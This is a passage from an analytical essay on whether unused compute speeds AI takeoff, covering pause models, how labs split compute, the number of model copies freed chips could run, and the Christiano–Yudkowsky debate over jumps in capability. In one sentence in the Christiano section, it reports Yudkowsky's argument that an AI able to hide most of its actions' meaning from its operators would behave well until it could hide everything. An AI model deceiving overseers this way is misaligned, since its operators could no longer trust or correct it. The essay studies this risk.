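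After a year's pause, one eighth of the laboratory's compute does the work that half did before. The laboratory can use that eighth for research, take the full 18 months and finish in month 30, leaving seven eighths of its compute for customers and safety research. The table compares the three schedules, as calculated from Gan's model.

| | No pause | Pause, then the old share | Pause, then replay |
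|---|---|---|---|
| Compute when research begins | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Share given to research | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Months for the first half of the scale | 15.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Months for the second half | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Growth at the very end, percent of the scale per month | 35 | 47 | 35 |
| Month in which takeoff ends | 18 | 23.2 | 30 |

A backlog therefore lets a developer move faster but does not force it to. A developer with competitors may still choose speed, because a laboratory that replays finishes almost seven months after one that goes back to its old share. Gan assumes that laboratories follow whatever rule applies to them. In practice, somebody would have to check that only an eighth of the chips was doing capability research, and Gan acknowledges that inspectors find it harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell training from inference.

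In the table, the backlog saves 6.8 months, 6 of them in the first half of the scale, where progress would have been slow, and less than one in the second. When research resumes, it is twice as fast as it would have been at the same capability without a pause. By the end it is only about 1.35 times as fast, because the laboratory that never paused has had time to build up its own compute. The second half, where Gan places most of the danger, is very short with or without a backlog.

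### Ten times less compute

Gan's equation includes compute in only one place, while the AI Futures Project's model includes it in more of the research process. In that model, the Automated Coder speeds up experiments, and later AIs also get better at research taste, which means choosing experiments well and learning from them. As coding gets easier, a shortage of chips limits experiments, so further gains in coding help less and less.

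In 2026 the group used a modified version of this model to estimate how much a tenfold cut in research compute would slow takeoff. The median estimate is that takeoff would be about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The calculation cuts the compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in the same proportion. It compares a laboratory whose compute is frozen at a tenth of its former level with one whose compute is frozen at the full level.

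The modification was to track the flow of compute, meaning how much a laboratory uses per month, whereas most earlier models tracked the total it had ever used. Suppose a laboratory has put 100 units of compute into its best model and adds 10 more each month. Its researchers then find a method that gets twice as much out of each unit. A model that multiplies total compute by software efficiency would immediately put effective compute at 200, as if the new method had improved training that finished years ago. In a model that tracks the flow, effective compute is still 100 that day, then rises by 20 a month instead of 10. If the laboratory loses nine tenths of its chips, effective compute rises by only 2 a month.

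Using the total gives the wrong answer for a cut in either of two ways. Dividing the total by ten would make the laboratory's best model suddenly much worse, although the laboratory still has that model. Leaving the total alone and letting better software multiply all of it would make the cut look too mild. The flow version avoids both:

dE/dt = T × S

E is effective compute, a proxy for capability. T is the number of training operations per year, and S is software efficiency, or how much each operation is worth. Software improves at a rate equal to research effort divided by a difficulty term, S^β. With a larger β, the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster as software improves.

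The slowdown, N, follows in three steps. First, fewer experiments mean less research effort, say by a factor q. Second, the smaller laboratory trains with a tenth of the operations, so to reach the same capability it needs better software than the larger laboratory had at that point, by a factor of 10/N once its progress has settled down. Third, it has to find those extra improvements when the easier ones are gone, which slows it by a further (10/N)^β. So

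N = q × (10/N)^β, or N = (q × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Gan's ε of 1/2 makes q about 3.2, the square root of ten. If software never got harder to improve (β = 0), N would also be 3.2. With β = 1 it is 5.6, close to the group's median. If improvements were so hard to find that software could not make up for any of the missing compute, N would be 10. β = 1 is only an illustration, but it shows why the two estimates differ. In Gan's equation a laboratory with less compute does its research more slowly, while in the AI Futures calculation it also gets less training out of what it discovers and has to make up the difference with discoveries that are harder to reach.

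The factor of 3.2 also compares progress at a single moment, with capability held equal. Compute keeps growing in Gan's analysis, so a laboratory that gave research a tenth of its usual share would finish in about 33 months instead of 18, or 1.8 times as long. The AI Futures comparison includes no such growth to offset part of the cut.

How much software can stand in for compute is uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses one parameter for the returns to software research. The parameter combines how fast improvements get harder to find with how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and progress speeds up without more chips only if it is above 1. In the AI Futures calculation, most of the uncertainty comes from how fast software is improving today. The next most important input is how much research slows when experiments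 lose compute, and that estimate is based on AI researchers' opinions. The model also treats all training as one continuous run, so it understates how much the cut in compute would affect a laboratory that had to start a new model from scratch.

The estimate is for a loss of compute, whereas the overhang argument concerns a sudden gain. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, four times the compute would make progress about 2.9 times as fast, with a range of 2.1 to 3.5. Progress would at first be four times as fast, because training speeds up immediately and software takes longer to respond. Putting this stronger effect into Gan's equation shortens takeoff after a one-year pause to 9.6 months, compared with 11.2. The estimated speedup is rough and probably too high, because at some point there would be more chips than worthwhile experiments to run on them.

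Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie progress even more closely to compute. They forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In their model, better algorithms come from spending on compute, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would take twice as long to double. This gives only limited support to the idea that compute sets the pace of progress. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so there was no period of slow compute growth to test the claim against. They also describe their experimental evidence as limited, and their model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

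### A steeper slope or a jump

In Gan's equation, capability is the same on the day research resumes as on the day it stopped. The backlog of compute makes capability grow faster from then on, and the AI Futures calculation works the same way. Neither can produce a jump in capability, so neither tests the claim in premise 2 that spare compute makes takeoff less continuous.

Jumps can still appear in practice, because developers build one model at a time. Suppose Gan's laboratory finishes a new model every three months, with the last one at the end of takeoff. The step to that last model covers 51 percent of the whole capability scale without a pause and 60 percent after a year's pause. The backlog makes this largest step about a fifth bigger, but the step is already very large without it because research gets so fast near the end.

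A much larger backlog could matter more. If a developer could suddenly use 100 times as much compute as it had put into its last model, it could train a model now with the compute that ordinary scaling would have supplied in 3.3 years. This assumes compute grows fourfold a year, which makes it grow a hundredfold in 3.3 years (log 100 ÷ log 4 ≈ 3.3). The model would still be weaker than one built at that later date, because it would lack the better algorithms that researchers would have found by then.

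If the developer puts all its compute into one six-month run, it covers 3.3 years of scaling in that time. It could instead scale up in two tenfold steps of nine months each, which would take a year and a half and still be more than twice the ordinary pace.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect compute to grow in steps rather than in one jump. Investors asked to fund a thousandfold increase would probably prefer to go up tenfold at a time and check the results before paying for more, because they would lose far more if they learned only at the end that the money was wasted. Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Both reasons apply well to an overhang of unspent money, since somebody still has to approve the spending and build the data centres. They apply less well to a backlog left by a pause, because companies have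 already paid for the chips and switched them on. The main drawback of a very large run is then that it takes chips away from serving customers.

Engineering problems would still slow progress. A developer moving to 100 times as many chips as it has trained on before has to connect them, keep them running together through frequent hardware failures, and find enough data to make the run worthwhile. A method that works at one size may fail at another, and a failed run on that scale is expensive. A careful developer would therefore try intermediate sizes first, even if it had no concern for safety, but a developer in a race might skip them.

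Even a single giant run passes through the levels between the previous model and the finished one. Suppose a run uses 100 times as much compute as the previous model, spread evenly over 100 days. It has used as much as the previous model by the end of day 1 and ten times as much by the end of day 10. The developer can test saved copies along the way, although an unfinished model is usually somewhat weaker than a finished one trained with the same compute. But the early levels go by in days, as in the earlier example of ten models in one month.

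### When earlier spending slows later growth

The idea of calculating takeoff speed from compute growth predates both models. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This takeoff starts much earlier than Gan's. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute the second AI would need than the first, then divided that by how fast effective compute would grow.

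Davidson's central estimate of the gap was 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000 times. Effective compute would grow about twentyfold a year (1.3 orders of magnitude), so crossing the gap would take roughly three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is terrifying even though no point is much lower than the one next to it.

Later work kept the structure of Davidson's model but changed its inputs. The model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms both improved faster than expected. According to the AI Futures Project, it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with updated data. The group's own model starts from trends in what AI can already do, rather than from Davidson's estimate of the compute needed to match a human brain.

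Davidson's figures imply that takeoff would last about ten months longer if developers had already raised their spending as far as it would go before takeoff began. Of the 1.3 orders of magnitude by which effective compute grew each year, about 0.3 came from higher spending, 0.2 from cheaper compute and 0.8 from better algorithms. Without the growth in spending, effective compute would grow by 1.0 order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap would take 3.5 years instead of 2.7. The difference would be somewhat larger if algorithms also improved more slowly for lack of new chips.

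That gain depends on when advanced AI arrives, as *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) explains. During a "ramp-up" phase, the compute in the largest training runs grows both because developers spend more and because each dollar buys more. The ramp-up ends once developers are spending as much as they are willing to, and growth then comes almost entirely from cheaper hardware. Spending more today can slow a later takeoff only if advanced AI needs so much compute that it arrives after the ramp-up. If it arrives during the ramp-up, higher spending mainly makes it arrive sooner, and developers still have plenty of room to scale up afterwards.

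As an illustration, suppose no developer will ever spend more than $100 billion on a training run, the price of compute halves every two years, algorithms stay the same, and advanced AI needs an amount of compute that costs $16 billion today. A developer that gets there in four years pays $4 billion and could then scale up 25-fold. A developer that rushes and does it now pays $16 billion and could scale up about 6-fold. Rushing reduces the overhang only fourfold, which is how much prices would have fallen in the meantime. It still leaves a large overhang, and there are four fewer years before advanced AI arrives.

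Now suppose the compute needed for advanced AI costs $1,600 billion today. Nobody can afford it until prices have fallen sixteenfold, which takes eight years. Developers already spending the maximum at that point have no room to scale up, so growth during takeoff is slow. If a rule had capped every training run at $10 billion, advanced AI would have arrived after about 14.6 years, and a developer could have scaled up tenfold as soon as the rule ended. In this case, using all available compute does make takeoff slower, as advocates of the overhang argument say, but it also makes takeoff start more than six years earlier.

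*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's summary of the work, also forecasts a significantly faster takeoff if AGI needs less compute. Assuming a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations using 2020 algorithms, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 40 percent, and shorter than three years at about 70 percent. Gloor cites the model's forecasts as a reason to doubt that the ramp-up will end in time, and argues that anyone who opposes limits on training because they want a slower takeoff must either be confident that advanced AI is far away or accept a worse outcome if it is close.

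*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* is less favourable to early spending. Investing more at an earlier date does not change the maximum speed of takeoff if investment reaches its maximum before takeoff, but makes takeoff significantly faster if it does not. This is partly because higher investment widens the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it, which lets AI researchers use up the available software improvements sooner.

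Under Gan's equation, a takeoff that started from the same point would last 26 months instead of 18 if compute doubled only every two years during takeoff, as it might with spending at its limit. If compute did not grow at all, the takeoff would last about 32 months. A takeoff after the ramp-up would therefore be noticeably slower, but it would still be over in two or three years.

We can't be confident that the ramp-up will end before takeoff. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that limits on chip production, investment and energy will slow the growth of compute in the near future, and the shortage of computing capacity that Steve Newman described in May 2026 fits that view. But a chip shortage doesn't cap spending, because manufacturers respond by building more factories. In the scenario behind Gan's 18 months, compute still grows eightfold during takeoff, far more than falling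 prices alone could explain. Spending is therefore still ramping up during that takeoff, and extra spending beforehand would mostly have made the takeoff start earlier.

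## How much compute goes to training, and what happens when training ends?

Premise 3 of the overhang argument is that using compute now shrinks the stock of unused compute. The most demanding version of the argument is that every chip should go to training the next model. AI companies use far fewer of their chips for that. They use a large part of their compute to serve customers and most of the rest for experiments.

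### How AI companies divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data (training material that AI generates), basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. Epoch estimates that final runs took 12.3 percent of it at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

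The table shows how much compute the two best-documented companies use to serve customers.

| | Share of compute for customers | Whom that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 25% | paying and free users |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | paying and free users |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at most 38% | paying customers only |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | paying customers only |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is the source of OpenAI's even split in 2025. Anthropic's figures come from the documents it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear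 it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and that is 27 percent of the total. (The article also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. That is more than the company's total, so it probably includes other research costs.)

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, concludes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers. That share includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models as well as research. The distinction matters because Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, capability research is the cheaper source if it takes more than 64 percent of compute. If free users and internal use account for 10 of the 73 points, research takes 63 percent and falls just short, which Gan acknowledges is possible.

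Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6 percent of its research compute, using rough labels from a single week in 2026. If that week was typical, safety research took at most about 4 percent of the company's compute spending.

### How large is the largest training run?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of it in total. Other chips ran social media recommendation systems, smaller companies' language models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

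These figures allow a rough estimate of the largest training run's share of compute. Half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research. If a tenth of that half went to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs used 5 percent of the company's compute over the year, or 0.5 to 0.75 percent of the world's. If all of that 5 percent went to a single three-month run, the run used 20 percent of OpenAI's compute while it lasted, or 2 to 3 percent of the world's.

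By the training version of the argument, this is a large overhang. OpenAI could have made that run five times larger with its own chips, and 33 to 50 times larger with all the world's AI chips. But OpenAI was already using most of its other research chips to build better models, so progress would have sped up by much less. Moving every chip that served customers to research would have doubled OpenAI's research compute. If research speed grows as the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, progress would have been about 1.4 times as fast.

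### Why not put everything into training?

A company that stopped serving customers would lose the money that pays for its chips. Kahn reported that Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of it from businesses that pay by usage. It had also committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that sum no matter how little its customers use. Companies also don't want to use most of their compute to serve customers, because that would in effect announce that further training was not worth the cost. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* explains that companies earn revenue from today's models partly to persuade investors to fund bigger ones.

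The need for experiments also limits how much of a developer's compute can go to the final run. A developer that put every chip into one run would have to choose the model's design, data and training method without testing them first. If it chose badly, it would waste months of its entire computing capacity.

A developer also has to balance the size of a model against how much computation it can afford for each answer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token of training data. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. A model with N parameters that learns from D tokens and writes Q tokens over its lifetime therefore needs

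6ND + 2NQ operations.

Training and running a model take equal compute when Q = 3D, meaning the model writes three times as many tokens as it learned from. Doubling the model's size, N, doubles both amounts. The developer could instead keep the smaller model and let it write twice as much reasoning before it answers. That also doubles the compute per answer, but it adds none to training, and the developer can use the longer reasoning only for hard questions. Which method improves answers more depends on the task, so developers use both. A company that trained the largest model its chips allowed would get one that takes a lot of compute to run.

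Training and inference also overlap. During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, so generating text takes up much of the computation.

### How many copies could the freed chips run?

When a training run ends, its chips can run the model they just produced. *If Anyone Builds It* raises this as an objection to the overhang argument. If building an AI takes more compute than running it, the end of training leaves enough hardware that could run many fast copies, and putting more compute into training would make this overhang larger.

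The number of copies follows from a few quantities:

copies = (C × e) / (T × o × w)

C is the number of operations in the training run, and T is its length in hours. The chips complete fewer operations per hour when generating text than when training the model, and e is the text-generation rate as a fraction of the training rate. Each token takes o operations, and the model needs w tokens to do what a skilled worker does in an hour.

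Assume that:

- the run takes 10²⁷ operations over 100 days, or 2,400 hours;
- the model has a trillion parameters, so each token takes 2 × 10¹² operations;
- the chips are a tenth as productive when they generate text (e = 0.1);
- an hour of skilled work takes 100,000 tokens.

During training, the chips complete about 4.2 × 10²³ operations an hour. When generating text, they complete 4.2 × 10²² an hour. An hour of skilled work takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the chips can run about 208,000 copies of the model, each working at the speed of one person. The copies can work all 168 hours of the week, so they do as much work as 875,000 people who each work 40 hours. The developer could also run a tenth as many copies at ten times the speed and get the same total work.

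The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which are round numbers. If an hour of work takes a million tokens, the chips can run only about 21,000 copies. If the chips are as productive at generating text as at training, they can run about 2.1 million. The size of the training run is realistic. It would need about 390,000 H100 equivalents (compute equal to that many of Nvidia's H100 chips) if each chip reached 30 percent of its top speed, and Epoch's median estimate is that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

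The formula also shows what happens if a developer follows the recommendation to train with everything. Since C = 6ND and o = 2N, the size of the model cancels out:

copies = 3De / (Tw)

A larger run frees more chips when it ends, but each copy of a larger model needs more chips, so the number of copies they can run grows in proportion to the amount of training data. If a developer increases model size and data in equal proportion, each grows with the square root of training compute. Putting all 1.74 million H100 equivalents into a run of the same length would use about 4.5 times as much training compute. The freed chips could then run about 2.1 times as many copies of a stronger model, or roughly 440,000.

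Newer hardware raises the number further. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Are the freed chips already busy?

Defenders of the overhang argument can reply that when a training run ends, other work is already waiting for its chips, such as experiments, serving customers or the next run. Compute was scarce in 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and that Anthropic rationed use during busy hours.

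A company that already serves many customers doesn't need the chips freed from training to run a new model widely, either. On OpenAI's 2025 figures, about 870,000 H100 equivalents served users. Under the assumptions above, those chips could switch from the old model to about 465,000 copies of the new one. The freed training chips could run another 208,000. If the old model was the same size, about 465,000 copies of it were already running, so the total number of AI workers would rise by about 45 percent. The main overnight change would be in how capable those workers are.

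But busy chips can be reassigned. Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are most active, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so it can already reassign some of its compute within a day. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and its own use. If copies of a new model were valuable enough, a company could postpone its next training run and turn customers away to free up chips for them.

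Whether the reply holds therefore depends mostly on how much better the new model is. Little changes if the old model could do nearly the same work, because the new copies replace workers who were almost as good. But if the new model is the first that can do some important kind of work, the number of AI workers who can do it jumps from zero. The Automated Coder is such a case if earlier models still needed human engineers for part of every project. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's whole stock of chips could run about 930,000 copies, however busy those chips had been the day before. The company would not use all of them this way, because AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Still, having every chip already in use offers little protection when a new model can do important work that earlier models could not.

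Some chips may be hard to switch from training to serving customers. Anthropic warned in its filing that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Gan models this problem at the end of takeoff, when capability research stops and frees half of a laboratory's compute. If all the freed compute can serve customers immediately, their share of the laboratory's compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent. In other versions of the model, the increase takes 6 to 24 months, or customers cannot use any of the freed compute.

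### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

Building more chips affects the overhang differently from using existing ones. In the ratio R/U, building a chip raises R, the compute a developer could reach, while using one for the most capable AI raises U, the compute in use.

In 2023, Altman cited a smaller compute overhang as a reason to prefer short timelines. A year later, in February 2024, news reports said that he wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. Critics saw a contradiction, because if a shortage of chips keeps takeoff slow, more factories would remove the shortage. Hadshar and Lintz had also argued for starting soon partly on the grounds that less spare compute exists now than will exist later. *If Anyone Builds It* calls Altman's 2023 argument an excuse for racing ahead. His argument could be right even if he was insincere, but the critics' objection to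 the factories does not depend on his motives.

Defenders of the plan answer that the danger comes from letting chips accumulate and then using them all at once. If every new chip goes into AI as soon as it leaves the factory, developers see what each increase in compute does before the next one arrives. They contrast this with a scenario where nobody invests in AI for twenty years while hardware keeps getting cheaper, and the first company to take AI seriously could then increase its compute enormously. Some add that AI chips are designed for particular kinds of model, so a very different and more dangerous AI might not run well on them.

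The critics reply that this is the wrong comparison, because without Altman's factories the world would still have an AI industry, but with fewer chips. Factories can also switch to making more flexible chips if those sell better, and extra supply of one kind of chip tends to lower the price of other kinds.

Both sides are partly right. If new factories double R and companies use the new chips as fast as before, U doubles too and the ratio stays the same, so the defenders are right that more chips need not mean a bigger jump. But the speed of takeoff also depends on how fast compute grows during takeoff, so factories that expand output in that period make it faster, even if no chip is ever idle. A larger stock of chips can also run more copies of any model that crosses an important threshold. The plan could make takeoff slower only if most of the expansion happened before takeoff began and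 growth then slowed.

### Does using compute now create more of it later?

In practice, R tends to rise along with U, because companies that use more compute attract money for more chips. Epoch reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, language models gained hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue, investors funded a building boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. By May 2026, annual investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion.

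Customers do more to attract this investment than training does. Training helps indirectly, by producing models that people will pay for. A laboratory that used all its chips for training and sold nothing would find it harder to persuade investors to fund the next data centre.

Epoch's figures show that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100 equivalents, while OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold, from 386,000 to 1.74 million. Counting every chip sold, the world went from having about 17 times as much compute as OpenAI to about 11 times as much. OpenAI therefore had less room to expand relative to its size, as premise 3 predicts. But the compute outside OpenAI grew from about 6 million H100 equivalents to about 18 million, so a developer whose new model could use any chip would have found almost three times as much compute at the end of the year as at the start.

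Developers can get some of that outside compute quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That was about half of its compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at nearly $10 billion. Renting becomes harder as more companies try it, and the hourly price of renting chips had already risen by about 30 percent by May.

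This reserve could shrink over the next few years. Epoch gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the world's stock. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Taking over everyone else's chips would then multiply their compute by at most 1.25, down from 5 at the start. After that, they can grow only as fast as factories produce chips. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its investment each year, which Epoch thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Premise 3 works best in this situation, but the world would have far more compute by then. If the world's stock triples every year, as in Epoch's example, it grows almost sixteenfold in the first two and a half years.

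Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to this growth. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

Buying so far ahead could create an overhang without any pause in development. According to Rijo, Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of compute by November 2026, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. But many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If demand fell short, Anthropic would have to pay for far more compute than its customers needed. It could cancel or resell some of it where its contracts allowed, but it could also move the rest to research and scale up suddenly.

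## Could a better algorithm cause a jump even if every chip is in use?

Premise 4 of the overhang argument is that better algorithms will not cause a jump. Suppose a developer is using all its chips and trained its best model with 10²⁷ operations over 100 days. Its researchers then find a method that gets the same result with 10²⁵ operations. The developer can now rebuild that model in a day. If it trains for another 100 days instead, it gets a model that would have needed 10²⁹ operations with the old method. The new method therefore creates a 100-fold overhang as soon as the developer adopts it, even though every chip was already in use.

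This kind of overhang is harder to contain than spare hardware because nobody has to buy or connect chips, and the method may leak. If it does, a competitor with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match the leader's old model. If the method also cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of 100, the freed chips in the previous section's example could run 20.8 million copies instead of 208,000.

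A single discovery worth a factor of 100 would make takeoff less continuous, while a rapid series of smaller discoveries would make it faster. Either would undermine premise 4, but the evidence on the two possibilities is quite different.

### Brains, apes and a new kind of AI

Human brains suggest that AI could become far more efficient. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about 100 watts. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI using much of the world's computing power might find algorithms and chip designs that soon let a thousand smarter AIs think thousands of times faster than people.

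The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a data centre can do the work of many people. A fairer comparison uses the previous section's example of 390,000 chips running 208,000 copies. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips draw about 273 megawatts in total, or about 1,300 watts per copy. That is 13 times what a person uses. The gap in learning is much larger. The 100-day training run uses about 655,000 megawatt-hours, while a person uses about 17.5 in the first twenty years of life, roughly 37,000 times less. However, the model learns far more facts than any person, and it learns them once for all its copies. Brains prove that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that ordinary chips can do it or that anyone will find the method in one step.

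Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intelligence has thresholds, and that humans crossed one as they evolved from apes. That change was gradual from a human point of view but far too fast for other animals to adapt. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a rough comparison of neuron counts, which about quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. The essay also imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal about a better test score, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of growth, transforms society.

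Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a much larger jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different learning algorithm, one that resembles the human cortex, will. Byrnes guesses that it will need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022, and that one gaming graphics chip might be enough. The argument for such an algorithm is that the brain's whole design has to fit in a small genome, and that evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people invented farming, science and computers without any change to the human brain's design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

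Byrnes also thinks that getting from the first impressive version of this AI to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time. It might happen within a single training run. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding by itself, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Most of the research would be finished by the time the AI could do anything useful. Neuroscientists have also published some 100,000 papers on details of the brain, which AI researchers could quickly use once they understood how the brain works in outline. Byrnes calls this a "neuroscience overhang".

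If Byrnes is right, it hardly matters whether developers keep their chips busy. Byrnes expects that when the new AI arrives, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, and companies can reassign chips that are already in use. Restricting large data centres would not help much either, because tens of thousands of groups could afford to train the new AI.

The compute estimate depends on Byrnes's opinions about which computations the brain performs, and other researchers could reasonably disagree with them. Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to search engines and programming tools. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 language models were completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level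 human supervision. A better algorithm could still exist, and this evidence makes it more likely that language models will help find it.

### Would a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known argument against jumps in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. This is because people who can make something valuable could usually have made a worse version a little earlier, and had a financial reason to do so. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

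Christiano responds to the ape comparison by arguing that evolution was not optimizing for technology or science. Easy improvements in those abilities did not spread until they happened to help apes survive. AI companies want useful products, so they would not overlook a simple change that made a model ten times better.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in a 2021 discussion that he and Christiano later published. He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added few new ideas to existing techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go. An AI's incentives can also change abruptly, because an AI that can hide 95 percent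 of what its actions mean from its operators has reason to behave well until it can hide everything. Yudkowsky thinks evolution's aims are irrelevant to the comparison with apes. A modest number of genetic changes produced a brain that could master many new fields at once, so changes like that must be possible.

Both expect precursors, but they disagree about how much an incomplete method can do and how long it takes to complete. If a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 100 arrives in five versions, each 2.5 times as efficient as the one before and four months apart, developers have sixteen months to study the intermediate models. If the method does nothing until its last part is in place, they have no intermediate models to study, even if researchers worked on it for years.

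The same disagreement applies to a large stock of chips that existing software can't use well. Someone who expects gradual progress can argue that an AI with slightly worse algorithms would have arrived earlier and started using those chips. The reply is that an earlier, weaker AI could use up the overhang only if part of the missing insight is useful on its own. Otherwise, an AI built without the insight would make poor use of the chips, however many there were, and the first AI built with it would have a large advantage over everything before it.

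Parts of a brain-like algorithm might be useful before the whole is complete. Evolution works in small steps, so most of the innovations behind the human brain probably helped the animals that first had them. But engineers who copy a brain may assemble its parts in a different order and get nothing useful until the last one is in place. Byrnes also challenges people who expect a gradual takeoff to name the obstacle that would keep a new kind of AI below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, even though it could already do impressive things. Inefficiency is a plausible obstacle. If the first working version needed a thousand times as much compute as the finished one, only large developers could train it, and researchers might need years to make it that much more efficient.

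The ape comparison shows that a small change in design can have very large effects. But it is weak evidence of how likely this is when companies are searching for such changes, and the Astral Codex Ten essay's author was persuaded not to give it much weight. The history of AI algorithms is more direct evidence.

### How much have single inventions improved AI?

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They replaced newer components of a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most single components made a difference of less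 than a factor of two. Their benefits also overlapped. Together, the newer components and the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM made training 7.9 times as efficient at this small scale, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

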